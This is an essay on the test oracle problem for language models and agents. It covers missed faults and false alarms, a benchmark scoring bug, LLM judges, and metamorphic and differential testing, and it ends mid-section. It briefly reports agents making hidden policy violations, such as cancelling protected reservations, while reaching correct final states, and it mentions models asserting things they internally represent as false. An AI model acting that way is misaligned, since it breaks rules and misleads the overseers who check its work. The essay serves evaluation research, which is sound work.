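# Automated interpretability as a solution to the test oracle problem

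## The test oracle problem and why language models have it

In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that accepts or rejects the behaviour of the program under test. The test oracle problem is that many programs have no such procedure. For example, a tester can run a route planner on a million pairs of addresses, but checking that each route is the shortest drive would take an independent source of shortest routes. People wrote the planner because they had no such source. The tester can spot an obvious error, such as a route across a lake with no bridge, but not a route that takes four minutes longer than the best one.

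Testers of language models face the same problem. Developers can collect millions of outputs, but most have neither a full specification nor a known correct answer to check them against. One proposal is to look inside the model. Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output, and automated interpretability uses software, often a second language model, to do this research. A tool of this kind that could tell right behaviour from wrong, with a known error rate, would be an oracle for the behaviours it covers. Software engineers have worked without complete oracles for nearly fifty years, and we can use their definitions to establish what any new kind of oracle must do.

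### From Howden's term to Weyuker's "non-testable" programs

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into an input, a program, an output and an oracle, using the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function correctly returns "false", but only someone who knows the rule about century years can confirm this. That rule is easy to find, but for most real programs the right answers are unknown in advance and take a lot of work to figure out by hand.

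*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). Testers of that period tended to assume that an oracle would be available. Elaine Weyuker argued in 1980 that this is rarely so. Weyuker's "non-testable" programs are those that people write to find an answer nobody yet knows. The route planner is one of them. Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, note that researchers now use "non-testable system" and "oracle problem" interchangeably.

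Weyuker also described how testers rely on partial oracles instead. In an example from Cem Kaner's essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, few people can say offhand what 1.465732 times 2.74312 is, but anyone can reject 7,000,000 as the answer. A partial oracle covers only some behaviours or properties, and its verdict may be wrong.

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 into four classes, according to where the verdict comes from.

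| Class | Source of the verdict | Example | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal statement of what the program should do | An assertion that an account balance never falls below zero | 317 |
| Derived | Other material, such as documentation, an earlier version, a second implementation or other runs | The new release must reproduce the old release's answers | 245 |
| Implicit | General knowledge that holds for nearly all programs | A crash is a fault | 76 |
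| No automated oracle | A person | A tester reads the output, and tools cut down how much there is to read | 56 |

The derived class includes metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs give suitably related outputs, and differential testing, which compares several versions of a program. It would also include a tool that reads a model's internals, because Barr and colleagues count any oracle that testers build from records of the system's executions as derived.

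Language models have since added another class of oracle, whose verdicts rest only on what the model learned in training. Mughal and Bilal had to introduce this category in their review of 83 studies in which a language model writes or acts as the oracle for ordinary software. In just over half of the studies, the oracle reaches its verdict without a specification. The reviewers test any such oracle by asking what one would cite to defend its verdict. A verdict read from a model's internals has no requirements document to support it, so one would have to defend it with a record of how often such verdicts were right in cases where somebody knew the answer.

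### Missed faults and false alarms

The survey's formal definitions are short. A test consists of things the tester does to the system, called stimuli, and things the tester then observes. Write *a* for one such sequence of stimuli and observations. An oracle *D* is a partial function from these sequences to true or false: it accepts *a*, rejects *a*, or, because the function is partial, gives no verdict on *a*. A probabilistic oracle returns a number between 0 and 1 instead, which suits cases where the tester can only estimate how likely it is that the behaviour is acceptable. The ground truth *G* is an imaginary oracle that covers every sequence and is always right. Nobody has *G* except in trivial cases. It serves as the yardstick for real oracles, through two properties:

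- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*): whatever the oracle accepts is in fact correct.
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*): whatever is in fact correct, the oracle accepts.

An oracle breaks soundness when it accepts wrong behaviour (a missed fault) and completeness when it rejects correct behaviour (a false alarm). Strictly, it also breaks completeness when it gives no verdict on correct behaviour, since it has not accepted that behaviour. "Missed fault" and "false alarm" are the more useful terms because a tester can measure how often each occurs, whereas soundness and completeness are all-or-nothing properties.

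Both the rate of missed faults and the rate of false alarms matter, because a useless oracle can be perfect on one of them. An oracle that rejects everything never misses a fault, so it is perfectly sound, while one that accepts everything never raises a false alarm, so it is perfectly complete. A report that an oracle "catches 95% of errors" is therefore uninformative without the false-alarm rate.

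### Internal states as evidence

Under these definitions, an oracle can use more than the program's output. Barr and colleagues take observations "in the broadest sense possible", and their examples include values on a screen, execution time, power consumption and the heat a machine gives off. Howden took a similar view in 1981, listing "intermediate traces of selected variables" among the kinds of test output in a passage that the software-testing site DevelopSense reproduces. Programmers check intermediate values daily with assertions, which are statements in the code that test the program's variables as it runs.

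However, an observation must be something that can be "discerned and ascribed a meaning significant to the purpose of testing", in the survey's wording. An ordinary variable such as `balance` meets this condition because a programmer named it, wrote the code that updates it, and can state what values it should never take. The internal states of a language model have no such labels.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software turns each token into a list of numbers, and the network passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list by combining it with the lists for earlier tokens, using fixed coefficients, called weights, that come from training. After the last layer, the network converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the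 network again. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change with each input, which makes them the closest thing a language model has to the values of variables in a running program.

A network with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, which is small by current standards, produces about 65 million activations for a 500-token answer, counting only those passed from layer to layer. No programmer chose what any of them stands for. Activations therefore count as evidence under the 2015 definitions only after someone has worked out what they mean, and any mistake in that work becomes part of the oracle's error rate.

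### What makes language models hard to judge

Earlier machine-learning systems had a kind of oracle. Developers of an image classifier, for example, score it against labels that people have given to each picture in a dataset. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, found reason to doubt even this oracle. They ran four well-known classifiers on 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, the standard test set at the time. For 2,269 of the pictures (4.5%), none of the classifiers had the official label among its five best guesses. Some of these will be classifier errors. But ImageNet has separate labels for "laptop" and "notebook", and for "tub" and "bathtub", so a classifier can disagree with the official label without being wrong about the picture.

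For language models, there is usually not even a flawed answer key. Suppose a lawyer asks for a contract summary that a client can understand. Nobody has written down the conditions it must meet, and a dozen quite different summaries could all be good. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that acceptable outputs in question answering, dialogue and code generation vary in style, structure and level of detail. Which outputs are acceptable may also depend on who is asking. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) give the example of a product manager and a technical lead who send the same query but need different answers. They write that correctness in such systems is "distributional rather than point-valued", so a check has to accept a range of outputs and still reject the bad ones.

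Random sampling adds another difficulty. The software draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. When a test passes on some runs and fails on others, the tester may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a defect or from chance. Always choosing the most probable token reduces the variation but does not reliably remove it, because differences in hardware and implementation can still change the result.

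The test oracle problem is worse for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools over many steps. Huo and colleagues note that an agent resolving an issue in a software project often takes more than 40 steps, and that a misreading of the instruction at the first step may surface only at the end. They add that many failures appear only in the trajectory, the full record of the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and results. Reading the trajectory helps a great deal, but it is still an output-based check, which covers only what the model receives and produces.

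Language models that write computer-checked proofs avoid the oracle problem. A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof, both written in a strict formal language, and mechanically verifies that the proof establishes the theorem. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind. These models sample at random like any other language model, and a theorem may have many acceptable proofs, so neither randomness nor having many good answers is enough to create an oracle problem. Unlike most requests to a language model, a formal theorem fully specifies what a correct answer must do.

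Without a specification, it is also harder to use the usual fallback of testing a sample of cases and generalising. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified their assumptions. Established methods need the range of possible behaviour to be bounded, so that a sample can represent the whole, though they don't need a list of every behaviour in advance. This condition is harder to meet for agents that choose their own sources and tools. According to the paper, evaluators rely so heavily on sampled behaviour because developers cannot interpret the internal mechanisms of their most advanced models. The case for interpretability as an oracle depends on how far that is still true, and for which properties.

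### Correct outputs and acceptable reasons

Testers can ask whether an output was correct, and also whether the system produced it honestly and for acceptable reasons. The answers can differ even for very simple programs. If the specification calls for adding two numbers and the code multiplies them, the code still returns 4 on the input 2 and 2. Testing researchers call this coincidental correctness, and Patel and Hierons cite it as a fault that comparing the outputs of several implementations cannot detect. Detecting it requires information from inside the program.

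For an adding function, the remedy is simply to try 2 and 3. For an agent, there may be no such convenient second input, and the process may matter as well as the result. A customer-service agent that refunds the right amount without confirming the customer's identity reaches the correct final state but breaks a rule. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues on simulated airline customer service, in which 8 to 17% of the agents' database changes were hidden policy violations even though the final state matched the reference.

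In that example, a careful reader could still find the evidence in the trajectory. Other facts about process leave less of a trace, such as whether a model asserted something that it represented internally as false. The distinction also affects what could serve as ground truth. People can check a summary's accuracy against the contract, but whether the model gave its real reasons depends on what happened inside it. Interpretability is attractive for questions about process because the answers lie inside the model, but this also makes its conclusions there the hardest to check against anything else.

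### Benchmark scoring is a fallible oracle too

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, may not provide reliable verdicts even for the tasks they contain. Two studies from late 2026 examined the scoring in a family of benchmarks where an agent serves a simulated customer and changes records in a database.

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a fault in a scoring function. To check whether the agent has left the database in the right state, the function resets the database, runs a reference solution and records the result, but it never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's own runner is unaffected because it records the agent's version before the reset. Chen's testing software scored every episode a second time, after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that changed nothing and said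 goodbye therefore passed the database check.

Chen then repeated the recorded actions of 4,320 episodes on clean databases, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. 1,244 episodes changed from pass to fail and none from fail to pass, so all the oracle's errors were missed faults. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 percentage points across the four agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, nominally first with 98.0%, fell to third with 64.4%. Qwen3.7-Plus moved to first with 73.1%, though its lead over the runner-up is within the margin of error. The fault is particular to setups that score after the session, so the figures are not evidence about benchmarks in general. But the reason it could go unnoticed applies more widely, because test runs rely on the oracle without checking it.

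Im compared several oracles on the same episodes, running 2,160 of them on a later benchmark of the family. The benchmark's own method scored each episode by checking the final database and the required actions against an answer key. An LLM judge, a language model that reads the transcript and returns pass or fail, also scored each episode. Companies use such judges for deployed services, where no answer key exists. Two people then labelled a sample of 120 episodes without seeing any automatic verdict, and Im weighted the sample to represent the whole set.

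Benchmark scoring agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 81.8% of episodes. It wrongly passed 7.0% of all episodes and wrongly failed 11.2%, taking the human labels as correct. The judge agreed with the labels in only 58.4% of episodes, wrongly passing 39.9% and wrongly failing 1.8%. People had labeled about 43% of the episodes as wrong, so benchmark scoring missed about one wrong episode in six, while the judge missed more than nine in ten. Benchmark scoring also failed about one correct episode in five. A rule that passed every episode would have agreed with the human labels 56.8% of the time, almost as often as the judge did.

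The judge was nevertheless very consistent. When it assessed the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with benchmark scoring on just 56.2% of episodes. This matters for the common remedy of querying a probabilistic oracle repeatedly and taking the majority verdict. Barr and colleagues show that this works if, for each behaviour, the oracle is more likely than not to give the right verdict, because repetition then averages out the noise. It doesn't help when the oracle strongly favours the wrong verdict, because repeated queries will keep returning that verdict.

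Stronger judges change the balance of errors more than they remove it. Im's sample contained 11 episodes in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, such as cancelling a reservation that the airline's policy protected. The standard judge passed all 11. The strongest judge in the study passed 6. Given the policy document as well, it caught all 11, but it also failed most of the episodes that were in fact correct. (A simple rule, which compared whether the task called for a change with whether a change occurred, caught all 11 too. That is less impressive than it sounds, since an unexpected change was part of the definition of these cases.)

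The exact numbers should be treated with caution. The agents and the standard judge were GPT-4.1 models from 2025, well behind current ones, and one of the two human labellers was the study's author. The labellers agreed on task correctness in 84% of episodes before they discussed their differences, and on whether the agent had complied with the policy in 74%, even after a meeting to align their criteria. Human judgement is the closest available stand-in for ground truth here, but a rough one. Reports of a new oracle's performance therefore need to include what it was measured against and how often that reference is wrong.

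### What an alarm is worth

Even when an oracle's error rates are known exactly, how far to trust its alarms depends on how common faults are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and an oracle flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. It will flag 40 wrong answers and about 48 correct ones, so more than half of its alarms will be false.

In general, if a share *p* of the answers is wrong, the oracle catches a share *c* of those, and it raises false alarms on a share *f* of the correct ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

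*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When faults are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Raising *c* from 80% to 100% in the example lifts that share only from 46% to 51%, while lowering *f* from 5% to 1% lifts it to 81%. Among Im's customer-service episodes, where about 43% were wrong, more than nine in ten of the same oracle's alarms would be real. A tool can therefore look far better on a test set half full of faults than it will in use.

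The alarms in the example still have some value. A person who reviews all 88 finds 40 of the 50 wrong answers by reading fewer than a tenth of the total. About 1% of the answers that the oracle accepts are wrong, compared with 5% of all answers. Whether the oracle is worth using depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm a missed fault does. It is much less useful for the faults that worry developers most, which they hope are very rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, the same oracle raises about 500 false alarms for every 10,000 answers and has a one in five chance of missing the deceptive one.

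## Metamorphic testing: checking related outputs against each other

Even when nobody knows the correct output for a single input, people often know how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For example, a tester may not know the shortest drive between two addresses, but closing a road can't make it shorter. If a route planner finds a 31-minute route, then a 29-minute route after the tester closes a road, at least one answer is wrong.

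Testers call this method metamorphic testing. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, credits it to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu, and lists Meta, NASA and Google among its users. The method needs neither an answer key nor access to a model's internals. An interpretability tool would be worth the extra effort only if it caught faults that metamorphic testing misses, or raised fewer false alarms.

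### Relations as test oracles

A metamorphic relation is a rule about two or more inputs and their outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ))

Here *f* is the function the program should compute, *R*ᵢ is the input relation and *R*ₒ is the output relation. Whenever the inputs satisfy *R*ᵢ, the correct outputs satisfy *R*ₒ. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input so that *R*ᵢ holds, runs the program on both and checks *R*ₒ. If *R*ₒ fails, the oracle rejects the program's behaviour.

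A program that computes sines can be tested with the identity sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*), which holds for every angle *x* in radians. The input relation is *x*₂ = π − *x*₁, and the output relation is that the two results are equal, within rounding error. From a source input of 1.2, the tester computes a follow-up input of about 1.9416. If the program returns 0.9320 for both, it passes. If it returns 0.9320 and 0.9187, at least one result is wrong. The tester can conclude this without knowing the sine of 1.2, but cannot tell from the test which result is wrong.

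Satisfying a relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A program that returns 2 sin(*x*) passes the test above at every angle. The relation sin²(*x*) + sin²(π/2 − *x*) = 1 catches this fault, because the doubled values give a sum of 4. A program that returns −sin(*x*) passes both tests but fails sin(2*x*) = 2 sin(*x*) sin(π/2 − *x*). A set of valid relations is therefore a partial oracle that raises no false alarms, and the faults it misses depend on which relations the tester thought of.

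The same scheme works for a language model if *R*ᵢ is "*x*₂ is a paraphrase of *x*₁" and *R*ₒ is "the answers are the same". Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a statement followed from a short description, contradicted it, or neither. For the original wording, it answered "neutral", which was correct because the description didn't establish that the man in it was performing rather than, say, playing at home. For a paraphrase, it answered that the statement followed. The original answer was right in this case, but a tester can't assume it always will be. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases where models got the original question wrong and a paraphrase right.

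All of this assumes the relation is valid. A standard textbook relation for shortest-path programs is that swapping the start and the goal leaves the length unchanged. This holds when every link runs both ways, but it would produce false alarms in a city with one-way streets. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls the source of relations the method's perennial weakness, since people usually guess them, mine them from data or crowd-source them. Mathematical optimisation is a rare exception because its theory supplies any number of provably valid relations. Language models can now write relations too, with mixed results. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models write 3,475 relations for ordinary software libraries and judged 77.3% of them applicable.

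### How many faults relations find in ordinary programs

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, measured how close a set of relations comes to a full oracle. They took five Java programs and used a tool to make 4,733 mutants, which are copies with one seeded fault each, such as a plus sign where there should be a minus. The original program supplies the correct output for any input, so the researchers had an oracle to compare with. (Researchers now test interpretability tools in a similar way, by training known flaws into models.)

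The relations came from university students with no commercial experience. After three hours of training in the method, each student worked alone for 90 minutes per program. They produced 99 distinct valid relations, and their trainers discarded 11 invalid ones. Before the researchers made any mutants, the students' relations exposed three real faults in the published code of two of the programs. One was a wrong array index in the matrix program. Of the 22 relations for that program, 17 caught it. The researchers fixed these faults and used the corrected programs as the reference.

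They then compared three ways of testing each mutant:

- Run 1,000 random inputs and count only crashes. This exposes n_c mutants.
- Run the same 1,000 inputs and compare every output with the reference program's. This exposes n_kc mutants, counting crashes as well.
- Check the relations on at most 1,000 inputs, with source and follow-up inputs counted together. This exposes n_MT mutants, again counting crashes.

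Counting only crashes is common practice. Qian and colleagues inspected 1,068 drivers, short programs that feed generated inputs to a software library, and found that 63.9% relied on crashes alone.

The oracle imitation measure is the share of the gap between crash-only testing and the full oracle that the relations close:

(n_MT − n_c) / (n_kc − n_c)

Suppose crashes expose 300 of 1,000 mutants, the full oracle exposes 900, and the relations expose 840. The measure is then (840 − 300) / (900 − 300) = 0.9. A value of 0 would mean the relations expose no more mutants than crashes do.

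| Program | Lines of code | Mutants | Relations | Measure with all relations | Relations needed, on average, to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours of a point | 153 | 698 | 16 | 0.96 | 5 |
| Simplifying a finite automaton | 929 | 1,660 | 16 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Packing several knapsacks | 808 | 1,905 | 27 | 1.02 | 4 |
| Multiplying sparse matrices | 259 | 212 | 22 | 1.18 | 3 |
| Covering a set with subsets | 211 | 258 | 18 | 1.00 | 6 |

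With all the relations in use, the measure ranged from 0.96 to 1.18. An arbitrary choice of three to six relations closed 90% of the gap on average. Of the 99 relations, 19 each closed at least 90% of the gap on their own, while 14 each closed less than 10%.

A value above 1 is possible because the two methods ran different inputs. On the same inputs, metamorphic relations could not beat a full oracle, because if a program violates a valid relation, at least one of its outputs is wrong, and a full oracle would reject that output. The oracle checked the outputs for 1,000 random inputs, while the relations also generated follow-up inputs, some of which triggered faults that the random inputs never reached. The measure therefore combines the quality of the verdicts with the quality of the inputs, and a score of 1.18 is partly due to the inputs.

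Liu and colleagues use an analogy to explain why so few relations are enough. Suppose a program should compute one polynomial but computes a different one, both of degree at most 10. The two can agree at no more than ten points, so a few checks at random points will almost certainly reveal the difference. Relations work in a similar way if a faulty program computes a function that differs from the intended one almost everywhere.

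The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to other kinds of program. All five programs were short and algorithmic, with clear specifications that a student could learn in an afternoon. The study also counted a mutant as caught if a single violation turned up in the whole run. That standard suits a programmer, who only needs to know that the code has a fault and can then fix it. But someone who relies on a language model's answers already knows that some will be wrong, and needs a verdict on each one.

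### The same method on language models

Cho and colleagues searched the literature for relations that suit language tasks and found 191. They implemented 36 of them. Some involve adding spaces, swapping in synonyms or paraphrasing. Another involves adding a negation, which should change the answer. They used these relations to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on question answering, sentiment analysis, judging whether one statement follows from another, and naming the relation between two entities in a text. The models violated the relation being tested in 18% of about 561,000 tests. The rate for individual relations ranged from 0 to 80%.

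The datasets came with answer keys, so the researchers could also check whether the model's answer to the source input was correct. They sorted the tests into four groups:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

(The figures are rounded averages, so they add up to 101%.)

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests. In about 27% of tests, it was wrong but the relation still held, so a single relation missed almost three-quarters of the errors in the original answers. Answers that passed were only slightly more likely to be correct than answers overall, with about 34% wrong compared with 37%.

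Unreliable answer keys do not seem to explain why the metamorphic relations missed so many errors. The key is least dependable in the task of naming relations, where it marked 87% of answers wrong, partly because it lists one relation where several are true. The metamorphic relations missed an even larger share of the errors in the other three tasks: about 72% in sentiment analysis, 79% in judging whether a statement follows and 88% in question answering.

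According to the paper, the two oracles are not directly comparable, because the answer key covers only the source input, while a violation may come from a mistake on the follow-up input. The 11% of tests in which the relation failed although the original answer was correct therefore include many real faults that the answer key could not reveal. Metamorphic testing was better at finding weaknesses in a model than at checking whether a particular answer was correct.

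### False alarms in language tasks

Cho and colleagues inspected a sample of violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be genuine faults. They took up to three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, which gave rare and common violations equal weight. The 62% is therefore an average over combinations rather than the share of all violations that were real. The paper gives the sample size as 967 where it describes the sampling and the result, but as 937 in its introduction, and two later articles repeat the lower figure. The higher figure is more likely because it appears twice in the detailed account, though the difference hardly affects the 62%.

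The false alarms had two main causes, and the more common was a faulty transformation of the input. A relation that introduces misspellings changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", an error severe enough that a model could reasonably misread the question. Whether a transformation preserves meaning can also depend on the task. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings should not change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may correctly raise its sentiment score.

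The other main cause of false alarms was how the software compared outputs. Free-form answers rarely match word for word, so it scored each pair for similarity in meaning and accepted pairs above a threshold. It often failed to match "unknown" with a sentence that meant the same thing, which caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. In other cases, the two answers differed but were both correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

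Such problems hardly arise with sines, where the tester can compute π − *x* almost exactly and compare two numbers. In language tasks, fallible programs, often language models, do both the transformation and the comparison, and their errors become the oracle's errors. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) report in *LLMORPH* that between 0 and 70% of violations are false alarms, depending on the relation and the task. Testers can therefore get a much better oracle by choosing relations that have produced few false alarms, but someone has to inspect violations by hand to identify those relations.

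Repeating a test does not separate real faults from false alarms, since rerunning a garbled question does not correct it. Cho and colleagues ran every failed test nine more times. Of the real faults they had identified by hand, 21% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 23% of the false alarms.

Formal logic can prevent most of these false alarms. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, gave models a list of premises and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or impossible to determine. They stored each problem both in English and as logical formulas, used a law of logic to rewrite a formula, and had a language model translate only the changed part back into English. For instance, "all birds can fly" becomes "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The two are logically equivalent, so the answer must stay the same. Answers are trivial to compare because there are only three possibilities.

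In a sample of 360 violations, they found five false alarms, or 1.4%. That may be slightly too low, because a language model screened the sample first and people checked only the 54 cases it flagged. Even so, it is far below the 38% in the earlier study. But the method has a narrower scope, since few requests to a language model translate into formal logic. In a companion paper also titled *LGMT*, Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026) describe a tool that lets users add their own relations. Before accepting a relation, the tool uses a theorem prover to check that the relation preserves the logic of a few sample problems.

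### Wrong in the same way twice

Choosing better relations can remove false alarms, but the tests can still miss faults. A relation that expects the same answer for two inputs can't detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer to both.

The models in the 2025 study date from 2023 and 2024, so their miss rate might have been a passing weakness. Results from 2026 suggest otherwise, though the models in them are no longer the latest either. Zhou and colleagues ran 3,091 pairs of logic problems on six models and used an answer key to count the pairs that a model got wrong twice in the same way. Dividing that number by all wrong answers to the original problem gives the share of errors that the relation missed:

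| Model | Relation violated | Original answer wrong | Wrong, but relation held | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26.8% | 26.7% | 16.4% | 62% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20.8% | 26.5% | 18.2% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 | 25.4% | 34.6% | 22.2% | 64% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 24.7% | 30.1% | 19.6% | 65% |
| o4-mini | 22.1% | 30.6% | 21.7% | 71% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 29.4% | 27.6% | 13.9% | 50% |

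The violation rate is also a poor guide to how often a model is wrong. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 made almost the same number of errors on the original problems, but Claude violated fewer relations, partly because it more often got both problems in a pair wrong in the same way. When the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, GPT-5.2's violation rate fell from 26.8% to 18.6%, but its error rate on the original problems fell only from 26.7% to 24.8%. The share of pairs in which it got both problems wrong in the same way rose from 16.4% to 18.2%.

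Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found a similar pattern with questions from finance exams and company reports. They changed each question in ten ways, including paraphrasing it, translating it, adding irrelevant material and reordering the options, and tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on three variants of each kind. They counted answers as consistent if they scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for consistency. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) were consistent. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant, so a stricter threshold would have caught few of them.

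By their counts, the check also flagged 1,577 of 21,156 correct answers as inconsistent, a false-alarm rate of 7.5%. In those cases the model did fail on another wording, which matters to someone testing the model as a whole. About 34% of all flagged answers were wrong, compared with 5.8% of those that passed and 8.7% overall. Consistency is therefore evidence of correctness, and a user who kept only the consistent answers would cut the error rate by a third. But most of the wrong answers passed the check, so the user would still keep them.

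Better reasoning may make this problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked models the same questions repeatedly, with reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. The study varied the random sampling, not the wording of the questions, but an error that recurs in every sample is also likely to survive a paraphrase.

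### Whether more diverse relations would help

Advocates of metamorphic testing can reply that these miss rates each describe only one kind of relation. A faulty sine program that passes one relation may fail another, and checking a negation might expose a wrong answer that checking a paraphrase missed.

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They asked four experienced testers to sort the students' relations into groups of similar ones. They then compared sets that drew each relation from a different group with random sets of the same size. The diverse sets exposed more mutants on average, and their results varied less. Both differences were statistically significant in 14 of the 20 combinations of tester and program. When the researchers pooled the four testers' groupings, though, the gain in the average number of mutants was not significant for two of the five programs.

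There is less evidence for language models. In the logic study, models violated about a third of the relations that renamed symbols or reworded the conclusion, but only 16% of those that rearranged the premises. This shows that some relations are harder for models than others, but not that they expose different errors. Zhang and colleagues found consistent errors under all ten kinds of change, and no single kind accounted for them. However, they scored each kind separately, so their figures do not show how many errors would remain consistent under all ten.

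In language tasks, adding relations can also raise more false alarms. This doesn't happen with a sine program, because its relations are valid and never flag a correct answer. If each of ten imperfect relations flagged 7.5% of correct answers, independently of the others, together they would flag 54% of them. In practice, several relations would often flag the same correct answers, so the total would be lower, but it would still grow with every relation added.

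The most promising additions are relations under which the answer should change, because they catch a model that gives the same answer regardless of the question. For example, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a claim and its complement cannot both be true, so a model that accepts both has contradicted itself. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one also passes this test.

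Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It will give that answer however the question is worded and in any language, and may well answer "no" when asked whether the capital is Canberra. To expose the error, a tester needs a relation between the capital and something the model answers correctly, such as which city Australia's parliament sits in. Such relations are specific to a subject, and writing them requires much of the same knowledge as writing an answer key. If the model's related answers are wrong in ways that are consistent with each other, no relation among them will reveal the error.

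## Differential testing: comparing independent versions

A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may pass every metamorphic test, but a second model may answer "Canberra". The two answers can't both be right, so the tester knows, again without an answer key, that at least one model has made a mistake.

Software engineers call this differential testing. The tester:

1. chooses an input, often at random;
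2. runs two or more versions of the program on it, such as competing products, successive releases or implementations written for the purpose;
3. compares the outputs and flags the input if they differ;
4. works out which version is wrong.

When the versions disagree, the tester still has to find out which one is wrong. A majority vote among three or more versions usually identifies the faulty one, but with only two, a person has to investigate. As a test oracle, the method misses a fault when the versions make the same mistake. It raises a false alarm about a correct output when another version is wrong, or when the outputs differ but are all acceptable.

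### From pseudo-oracles to compiler testing

Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker proposed this remedy in 1981 for the "non-testable" programs that Weyuker had described. A second team would write another program to the same specification, and the tester would compare the two programs' results. Davis and Weyuker called the second program a pseudo-oracle, since it can be wrong too.

Engineers also ran several versions side by side in finished products. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and the system acts on the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives examples with two versions. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. A Swedish railway system turned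 its signals red when its programs disagreed. Some engineers argued that two versions would also make testing cheaper, because a tester could run both on a huge number of inputs and assume the output was correct whenever the two outputs agreed.

Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor, suit differential testing well. Many compilers exist for the language C, and a program should behave the same way whichever one translates it. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Test software compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. Each run printed a number computed from the final values of the program's variables. If one compiler's number differed from the majority's, that compiler probably had a bug.

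Most of Csmith's complexity comes from ensuring that each program has only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose effect is undefined and 52 where a compiler may choose between several behaviours. If a test program depended on any of these, two correct compilers could produce different results, causing a false alarm.

Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until they are fixed. Some of the reported bugs were crashes, which a tester can notice without comparing anything, but every compiler also produced wrong code without any warning. For example, a version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux compiled a short function so that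 it reported 1 to be greater than 255.

Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, so the votes were always clear. They suggest this is because most of the bugs were in the optimisation stages, where each compiler works on its own internal representation of the code. They acknowledge that they would not have noticed a mistake that all the compilers made.

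Differential testing reached neural networks in 2017 with *DeepXplore*, a tool for testing image classifiers, driving systems and malware detectors. The tool is now mainly of historical interest. It started from an input on which several networks agreed and altered it step by step until they disagreed. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks, including a driving network that steered into a guard rail when the road image was slightly darker. DeepXplore used the networks' internals to search for inputs that would expose errors, but it identified the errors only by comparing outputs.

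### Whether separate versions fail separately

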